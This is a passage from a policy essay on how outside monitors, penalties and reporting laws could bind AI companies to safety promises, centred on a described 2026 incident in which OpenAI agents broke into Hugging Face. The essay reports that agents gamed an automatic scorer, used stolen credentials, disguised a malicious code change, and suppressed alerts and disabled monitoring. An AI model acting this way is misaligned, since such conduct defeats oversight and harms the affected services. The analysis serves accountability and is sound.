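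The outside investigators also showed how the agents had organised themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. According to METR's summary, others set traps to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and recruited "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs to set the traps off. When the investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human, they found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. This large case is evidence against relying on agents to report one another as a way to prevent failures. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) found the outsiders' report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which had mostly confirmed what readers already knew.

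The investigation's scope was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators reviewed came from 7 to 13 July. They had seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test's design had contributed to the incident. They did not assess whether safeguards had worked, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour.

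Those questions are the most useful for someone who wants to know whether the failure will return. The week under study began the day after OpenAI finished its repairs and ended six days before agents took control of the package service again. It left out the first message board in May and gave the investigators almost no information about the warning of 27 June. They read one transcript from before the clean-up of 6 July, and only because they asked for it. A narrow scope is reasonable for a quick first study, and METR was open about it. But OpenAI chose the dates, and a company under investigation should not decide when its incident started. A better rule would let the monitor examine as much of the period before and after an event as it needs to explain what happened.

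OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. These terms were better than those for GPT-5 in 2025, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

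The investigators also admitted in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and it is good evidence of the investigators' honesty, but it also shows that a monitor's judgment can be influenced when its next investigation depends on the goodwill of companies like the one it is investigating.

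*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reports gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July.

### Whether staff can talk to a monitor

A monitor learns from records and from engineers who know which records to ask for. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely engineers can speak. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

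*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed over the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors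 into the company.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. A researcher can have permission to talk to an investigator and still pass on something the company had told staff to keep secret. A company can also enforce a secrecy rule more strictly against people whose messages embarrass it. Judging between these possibilities would require reading the messages and the policy, and comparing how OpenAI treated other breaches.

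Whoever is right, the safe choice for OpenAI's remaining employees is to say less to the next investigator. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs, that one of the three blames his contact with METR, and that the company has not explained what was and wasn't allowed.

A company can reduce this problem by setting the limits in writing in advance. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its cybersecurity incidents with wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. These terms are clearly better than those METR had at OpenAI. However, the agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic consents.

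A guarantee should name the people at the monitor with whom staff may discuss anything except a few listed subjects, and it should let staff speak to them without a manager in the room. Before the company disciplines someone over a conversation with the monitor, an outsider should confirm that the person broke a written rule. Trade secrets would still be protected, because these protections would not cover anyone who took them to a competitor or a newspaper.

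### Facebook's two sets of assessors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has tried both weak and strong monitoring on Facebook. In 2011 it accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Under the final order of August 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have a qualified outside professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, and FTC staff had to approve the choice.

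On paper, this arrangement was far stronger than a six-day visit by invitation, because it lasted two decades, had legal force and let a regulator veto the assessor. But the accounting firm PwC largely checked whether the controls Facebook described were operating. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC found only limited evidence that Facebook had checked how Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry phone handled its users' data, The New York Times reported five years later. PwC still certified the programme as effective, and the public copy of the assessment omitted that finding.

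PwC reached the same verdict for the two years up to February 2017. Yet in December 2015 Facebook had learned from a newspaper that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that the quiz's developer might have passed on data about up to 87 million people. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that assessments under such orders were not really audits, because the assessor could base its conclusions on what the company's managers said.

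The FTC announced a new order in July 2019, along with a large fine, and a judge approved it the following April. It changed how the assessor worked:

- The assessor must gather its own facts, take its own samples and run its own tests, and may not rely mainly on what managers assert.
- The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve it.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board.
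- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.

The results were also different. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. It proposed barring Meta (formerly Facebook) from releasing new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied with the order. Meta fought the proposal in court.

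Better rules probably helped produce a more honest assessment, since an assessor that has to run its own tests has more chances to find a fault. But the assessor was also a different firm, the programme was larger, and everyone involved had been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal. One company under two orders is therefore much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment with 473 plants.

An AI company could easily repeat the mistake of the first Facebook order by accident. It might promise that agents will work only in approved sandboxes and hire a respected firm to confirm that every sandbox has an approval form. The firm could honestly certify this while agents exchanged messages through a package service that nobody had thought to list on the form.

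### A recall that the regulator reopened

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can open a "recall query" after a carmaker recalls and fixes a vehicle, to find out whether the fix works. Neither METR nor PwC could do the equivalent.

It did this with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but needs the driver to pay attention. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, and found patterns in the remaining 467:

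| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid | 211 |
| The car left the road when tyre grip was low, for example on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes that NHTSA investigated were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse of the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it disagreed with the analysis. Its software update made warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

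NHTSA opened the recall query in April 2024, four months later. It had reports of crashes in updated cars and early results from its own tests. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May it told Tesla that it had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and asked for data to compare how drivers used Autopilot before and after the update. By late 2025 NHTSA had not announced a decision on whether the remedy was adequate.

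The figure of 20 crashes, like Mexico's count of uninformed prisoners, lacks a total to compare it with, in this case the miles that updated cars had driven on Autopilot. It was still enough to justify a query, which requires only a reason to look closer. The crash figures were also incomplete, because even a regulator with legal powers depends on what the company's equipment detects. Tesla mainly received data about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

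The concern about drivers reversing the remedy also applies to AI safeguards like those that were off in OpenAI's July tests. A monitor should ask who can switch a remedy off, how often they do so, and what happens then.

A recall query also suggests a rule for when to reexamine an AI company's fix. If any event in the covered class occurred after the fix, the monitor could investigate without a new invitation. Under that rule, the monitor could have reviewed OpenAI's 6 July repairs two days later, if somebody had noticed the new escape and reported it to the monitor.

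| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Facebook order of 2012 | Facebook order of 2019 | NHTSA recall query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | OpenAI's invitation; no fee, free model use | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with FTC approval and power of removal | Government |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Facebook's privacy controls | Privacy programme set out in the order | NHTSA decides |
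| Access | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Largely controls and evidence that Facebook presented | Assessor's own samples and tests | Company data that NHTSA can demand; its own car tests |
| Duration | Six days on site | 20 years | 20 years | Until NHTSA closes the query |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact | Redacted copies | Report to the FTC and Facebook's board | NHTSA publishes its main findings |
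| Power to halt | None | None for the assessor | None; the FTC proposed one in 2023 | NHTSA can order further action |

NHTSA does best in almost every row, but it has taken far longer than METR, which published within a month. A company could use both kinds of monitor, with a small team that arrives within days to preserve the records and a permanent body that returns to check whether the fix has lasted.

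### Capture, expertise and secrets

Sceptics say that monitors end up serving the companies they watch, and the Gujarat experiment, PwC's certificates and METR's footnote all support them. But when the researchers in Gujarat changed the terms the auditors worked under, the auditors behaved differently, so capture depends at least partly on how the monitoring is designed.

Several of those changes would suit AI. A regulator or an industry fund could collect fees from all the large developers and assign monitors from an approved list, so that no company could reward a lenient monitor with more work. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed similar protections in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Few organisations can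 do the work, so an approved list would be short at first, and assigning monitors at random would achieve less than it would with a longer list.

That shortage is the basis of a second objection, that outsiders lack the expertise. The amount of material makes this worse. Semafor compared the text of the transcripts in the METR study to 10,000 typical novels, which would take three people about nine years to get through if each read a novel a day. AI agents did most of the reading in the study, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

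The investigators reported that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it an innocent description, but Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. An automatic search for tampering also missed some of the tampering by the agent that had started the main message board. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, though they noticed no case of it.

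A monitor could have models from several developers read the same records and check where they disagree. It could also plant a few invented incidents in the transcripts and count how many the models find. If they find only six out of ten, they are probably missing many real incidents too. The monitor could draw on the company's technical knowledge under strict terms. The US agency that investigates air accidents, for example, lets manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts but keeps them out of the analysis. Public bodies can also lose their own experts, as NHTSA did when government job cuts in early 2025 removed several members of its small team on automated driving.

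Companies also worry, with some reason, that monitors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from one researcher's cloud computer and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems while a flaw in a public website could have exposed unpublished test data, including some outputs from sensitive models. An outside researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive data in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and hired a head of security.

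A monitor that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target, and its promise to be careful is no more reliable than a company's. The best protection is to give the monitor more access but have it retain less data. At OpenAI, the investigators worked with the transcripts on the premises, and OpenAI then sent them the investigators' draft and some supporting material. METR also separates its data into four levels of sensitivity and restricts access to the top two.

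The need to keep some information secret is a weak reason to let the company edit the findings, because an outsider can check what was removed. When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR reviewed the unredacted version and concluded that the cuts were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. A guarantee could make this routine by having the company propose redactions with reasons and having an outsider who has read the full text tell the public whether anything important is missing.

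### Matching the monitor to the promise

Brundage and colleagues also proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much on trust. At the fourth, they check continuously and can detect attempts by the company to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a starting point for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

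The scale partly resolves each objection, because a company does not have to open everything to everyone at once. It also makes the word "audited" harder to abuse, since readers can ask at what level. The METR and Redwood study would rank near the bottom of the scale on time and scope, although the investigators saw unedited reasoning that few outsiders see. The highest level is still largely an aspiration, because nobody has shown how to rule out deception by a company that controls the computers, the logs and the models that read the logs.

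How much access an outside monitor needs depends on what the company has promised. If it has promised that one route out of a sandbox will stay closed, the monitor can try the route once a month and doesn't need to know how the model was trained. A promise about how often agents leave their sandboxes requires more access, because the monitor has to run its own hidden scenarios on each new model. If the company has promised to pause work after certain alerts, the monitor needs a live copy of the alert log and the phone number of someone who can stop a run.

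It is harder to say whether the monitor should have the power to stop a run. Its staff may not know what else depends on the system, and if they can be blamed for an unnecessary halt, they may hesitate as much as OpenAI's on-call staff did. The FTC's proposal for Meta suggests a compromise: work stays paused until the monitor confirms in writing that the promised measures are in place. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed the monitor's written confirmation before it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A monitor that asked to see the rebuilt package service withstand a day of attacks would probably have refused to give it.

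## What would bind a company to its promise

A monitor's refusal matters only if the company would lose something by ignoring it. Most companies probably mean what they promise just after an incident, but the promise is harder to keep a year later, when a competitor is about to release a better model and keeping it would mean a two-week delay. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. People will not believe a promise if they can already see why its maker will want to break it.

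### Promises that are costly to break

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. One of his examples was a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that could not be sued would struggle to find lenders or business partners.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied the idea to English kings in 1989. The Stuarts had forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and the king could no longer change the terms of a loan by himself, so lenders were willing to lend the crown more. By North and Weingast's figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

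However, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution. Lenders apparently wanted a record of repayment as well as better institutions. An AI company that accepts strict rules after an incident should likewise expect a delay before people trust it.

### When keeping a promise pays

Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a promise, *q* the chance that somebody detects the breach, and *L* what the company loses if they do. Breaking the promise brings in *G* and costs *qL* on average, so the company does better by keeping it when

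*qL* > *G*

Suppose a company has promised to pause any test after a severe alert until an outsider approves a restart. The figures here are invented. Waiting would delay a product and cost $20 million. If the breach came out, the company would lose $100 million in fines and customers, but there is only a one in ten chance of that. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company gains by breaking its promise. Changing any one of the three quantities can reverse the result:

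| Change (invented figures) | *q* | *L* | *G* | *qL* | Does keeping the promise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100m | $20m | $10m | No |
| An outsider reads the alert log | 40% | $100m | $20m | $40m | Yes |
| A larger penalty | 10% | $300m | $20m | $30m | Yes |
| Tests that staff can stop and resume cheaply | 10% | $100m | $5m | $10m | Yes |

Engineers can help with the last row by making it possible to halt one kind of test while everything else keeps running. A pause then costs less, and managers have less reason to avoid it.

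The formula treats a company as a single person doing a calculation. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June 2026, they may have misjudged the alert, and a fine cannot deter people from a mistake they don't know they are making. Even someone who breaks a promise on purpose may have collected a bonus and left before the company pays.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. A company worth $50 billion stands to lose the same amount whether it causes $50 billion of damage or $500 billion. A government may also be unwilling to impose the loss if its own hospitals and army depend on the company's models.

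### Five tests of a written commitment

Outsiders can rarely measure *q*, *L* or *G*, but they can read what a company has promised and ask whether it contains:

1. a named measure, so that people know what the company will build, change or stop;
2. a date;
3. a pass condition, meaning a result that would count as success and another that would count as failure;
4. a check by somebody outside the company;
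5. a consequence if the company misses the date or fails the check.

A company would pass all five tests if it promised that from 1 November its monitor would catch at least 90% of the violations that an outside tester planted in its evaluations, and that it would suspend evaluations whenever the monitor caught fewer. The first four tests make a broken promise more likely to be detected, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise if the promise is too vague. The fifth determines how much the company loses if it breaks the promise.

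OpenAI published its plan to prevent another Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, in four parts. Many of its lists appear under the words "Changes made", but OpenAI describes much of the work in them as still in development. Sorted by what the company actually reported, the main items are these:

| Part | In place | Under way | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Technical controls that keep high-risk work off the internet, directly or through another service | More isolated sandboxes; hardened supporting services; tools to halt evaluations by type | Continuous attacks on its own defences by AI agents |
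| Monitoring | Required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic termination when staff do not answer an alert | Monitoring of all work in which models have tools; notification within 30 minutes; fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems |
| Alignment | A hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken; training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | More evidence of alignment before the large run goes ahead |
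| Incident response | An expectation that staff pause work if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | Triggers for escalation by severity; clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run | Earlier recognition of warning signs |

OpenAI's containment measures are specific. High-risk code has to run in its own virtual machine, behind one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a separate layer around the wider cluster of computers. OpenAI also said that a single compromised service should not, by itself, let anyone reach the internet or another internal network. That could easily become the pass condition for a test in which someone takes control of one service and tries to get out. But OpenAI did not promise such a test by any date, or say what it would do if the tester succeeded.

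*Monitoring.* Notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something is only a goal, and the 30 minutes in OpenAI's pause rule start only when the alert reaches staff. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass before anyone had to stop the agents.

OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. They will probably do less well on a failure that nobody has studied.

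The promises about alignment are the vaguest. OpenAI plans to improve the "coverage, sensitivity, and consistency" of the models that score behaviour during training, without saying how much improvement would be enough. It also plans to set thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves in training, but it has not published them.

The hold on the largest training run is the most persuasive part of the plan because it requires a sacrifice from OpenAI, which reported significant expense and delays to its research. Yet OpenAI alone decides when it has enough evidence to go ahead, and it has not said what that evidence would be. A commitment is supposed to bind a company when waiting becomes too expensive, but OpenAI can end the hold at that point.

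The pause rule for incident response specifies an action and a time limit, so staff can tell whether they have followed it. But it applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still developing the framework that defines severity. Until the framework exists, someone who wants to keep a test running can call the alert less severe.

None of the items in the plan has a completion date. OpenAI named two reviewers of the work, its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board, but neither is an outside check. It also specified no consequence for missing an item. Nobody could reasonably expect every repair to be finished five weeks after the disclosure, and the plan is more detailed than most companies' accounts of their failures. But most of the plan describes work that OpenAI could slow down or abandon without visibly breaking a promise.

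### What OpenAI reported by October

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it was deploying misalignment monitoring broadly. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reported that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This claim is firmer than a stated goal because a single unmonitored run would prove it false.

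But the August requirement began at Sol, a less capable model, and applied to work with tools. The October statement does not make clear whether OpenAI now monitors all such work with models between Sol and Astra. This matters because the research model that led the break-in was comparable in scale to Sol.

Monitoring every run is also of limited use if agents can interfere with the monitor. Early in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An outside check should therefore include an attempt to switch the monitor off.

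### What incident-reporting law adds

A company can choose which of its promises to publish, though reporting laws limit that choice. Each of the two most relevant laws is strong where the other is weak.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still report under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

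Under the code, a company reports the chain of events, what it has done or plans to do in response, and a root cause analysis that must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing these fines on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

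The Act's main weakness here is that its duties concern models a company puts on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing before release. The Next Web pointed out that the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. OpenAI has a weaker argument that the rules exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because customers could already use it.

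California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Large developers also have to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

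According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company does not have to identify the cause or describe a fix. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill also sets no particular standards for how companies manage catastrophic risk and only requires them to explain what they do.

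The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause.

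SB 53 may do more for the chance of detection than these limits suggest. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now go to the authorities when they believe a developer has failed to report a critical incident or is not following its published safety framework. An employee who knows what happened is often the person most likely to expose a breach. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so in the invented example above, the penalty for one violation would not outweigh the $20 million gain even if detection were certain.

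The public learns little from either system. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and that the state will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. A better rule would combine California's coverage of internal models, Europe's root cause analysis, and a public summary of what the company has promised to change.

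### What California wants a court to order

California had obtained binding promises from OpenAI before the incident. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed an agreement with it that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. That promise was easy to keep, and it did not prevent the break-in.

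Bonta, the Attorney General of California, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He asks for abatement (removing a danger to the public), an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), civil penalties and other equitable relief. Rijo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the state wants orders about how OpenAI tests its models. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

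The penalty is $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000. If the judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safeguards and counted each person as a violation, it would be $2.5 billion.

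Surrendering profits is a weak deterrent on its own. If a company gains *G* by breaking a promise, has a probability *q* of being caught, and must then hand back the gain and face a further penalty *L*, it expects to lose *q*(*L* + *G*). Without the further penalty, it expects to lose only *qG*, which is less than *G* unless detection is certain, so it still comes out ahead on average.

The injunction could matter most. A judge could take measures from OpenAI's own August plan, add deadlines and criteria for meeting them, and order the company to report on its progress. If OpenAI then quietly dropped a measure, it could be held in contempt of court. The state would still need a way to detect violations, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

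Two other cases seek remedies that would change a company's incentive to keep its promise in other ways. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would add an outside check. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An order that bound all five would reduce the gain from breaking a promise, since a company that paused would no longer lose ground to the other four.

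### Colombia's conditional penalties

A fine also stops giving the company a reason to keep its promise once the company has paid it and the case is closed. Colombia's peace settlement avoids this problem by making leniency depend on later conduct.

The Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas made peace in 2016, after more than fifty years of war. They created a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, to deal with the war's worst crimes. Those who fully admit their part at the start face five to eight years of restricted liberty outside an ordinary prison, doing work that helps repair the harm, such as clearing landmines. Those who admit it only later can spend five to eight years in prison. Those who deny it and lose at trial face 15 to 20 years.

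People keep the lighter treatment only if they go on telling the truth, contribute to reparation and stay out of armed conflict. When someone appears to break these conditions, the judges hold a proceeding and assess how serious the breach is, and they can withdraw benefits or expel the person to the ordinary courts.

The threat did not keep everyone in the agreement. In August 2019 Iván Márquez, who had been the FARC's chief negotiator, and other commanders announced that they were taking up arms again, and the court expelled members of the group. Most of the roughly 13,000 people who had left the FARC under the agreement did not join them. Conditional penalties were probably only part of the reason, since many were tired of war and had families and new work. The court was also slow, and first sentenced the FARC's former leaders in September 2025, almost nine years after the settlement.

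Colombia also shows that the party offering leniency has to be credible. More than 400 former FARC members have been murdered since the agreement. A reduced sentence is worth much less to someone who does not expect the State to keep them alive.

### Permission that lapses and money in escrow

An AI company could accept a similar condition on its right to resume dangerous work. After an incident, it would restart the tests under a permission that expires after, say, 90 days unless an outsider confirms that the promised measures are working. Under an ordinary plan, by contrast, work continues until somebody finds the authority and courage to stop it. A contract or court order could create the permission, or a government could make it part of a licence.

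The permission should end at once if the company fails to take a promised measure or hides an event, but an event that the company reports should lead to a short pause and a review. If the permission ended whenever an agent left its sandbox, staff would have a strong reason to overlook escapes. As in Colombia, a partial penalty is easier to believe, because an official who would hesitate to shut down a whole company may be willing to suspend one type of test.

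A company can also back its promise with money. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a sum and releases it when the company has met agreed conditions. A 1977 US law requires a version of this for coal mining. A mining company has to provide a bond before it digs, and the regulator releases it in stages as the company refills the pit, restores the soil and shows that plants have grown back. The money is available even if the company later loses interest in the site.

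An AI company could deposit money on the day it announces its plan. It might recover a third when an outside tester fails to escape the rebuilt sandbox, another third when the next model passes the regression test, and the rest after two years without an unreported event in the covered class. Schelling recommended splitting large promises into small ones in this way, because each side then risks less at each step and can see how the other behaved in the previous one. Forfeited money should go to those the company harmed or to safety research, but never to the monitor, because that would reward it for finding failures.

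Under the mining bond system, regulators let some large coal companies guarantee restoration work with their own finances instead of outside money. Several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, leaving states at risk of paying billions of dollars for restoration. An AI company that promises to pay a penalty later could likewise be unable to pay when it is due. The deposit must also be large enough to deter the company. If breaking its promise would gain it $20 million and the chance of detection is 25%, it would still expect to profit with any deposit below $80 million.

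### Do heavy penalties make companies hide incidents?

Every proposal to raise *L* meets the objection that *q* will fall. A company that expects a ruinous penalty can delete logs, write vague reports or avoid looking for failures. After Bonta put OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control in the opening pages of his complaint, lawyers at other AI companies may well conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

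Aviation is good evidence for the objection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly done the same thing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots distrusted it because the agency could also punish them. NASA, which could not punish anyone, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

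Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes. The country's air traffic control company, Naviair, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, when controllers had kept most of their mistakes to themselves.

However, Denmark kept some penalties. Its protection did not cover gross negligence, and failing to report was an offence. Fear of the regulator also does not always stop companies from reporting. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that US industrial facilities were more likely to disclose their own environmental violations when regulators had recently inspected them, and when disclosure brought immunity from some penalties. In California, OpenAI gave its figure to Bonta's office, which had already served it with an investigative subpoena in late September.

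The evidence therefore supports a large difference between the penalty for a reported breach and the penalty for a hidden one, and lower penalties across the board would miss the point. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics of self-reporting in 1994. Let *R* be the penalty for a deliberate breach that the company reports itself, and *L* the total loss if somebody else exposes it. The company has no reason to break its promise, and a reason to confess if it does, when

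*G* < *R* < *qL*

A lower penalty for reported breaches encourages honesty only if hidden breaches are likely enough to be detected. With the invented gain of $20 million and a one in ten chance of detection, penalties of $25 million for a reported breach and $300 million for a hidden one would work, because the expected penalty for hiding, *qL*, is then $30 million. If the chance of detection fell to one in twenty, *qL* would be only $15 million and hiding would pay again.

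An accident is different from a deliberate breach, because the company did not set out to gain from it. If an agent gets out of its sandbox despite every promised measure, the company should not be fined if it reports the escape promptly, though it should still compensate anyone harmed and repair the cause. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to classify under this rule, because nobody at the company intended it, but staff had seen two warnings and carried on. A guarantee should settle such cases in advance by counting it as a deliberate breach if work continues after a severe alert without the promised pause.

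## Why failures have recurred after promises that they would not

Penalties give a company a reason to keep its word, but a failure can recur even after the company has done most of what it promised. This happened with a chatbot, a fleet of driverless taxis and the space shuttle.

### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to public posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI removed it. Babuschkin thought "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt and had spotted the problem.

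On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. In a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints in full, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

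Late on 7 July xAI updated Grok's code. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In an apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the update had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". It said it had found the harmful lines by experiment, removed the old code and "refactored the entire system".

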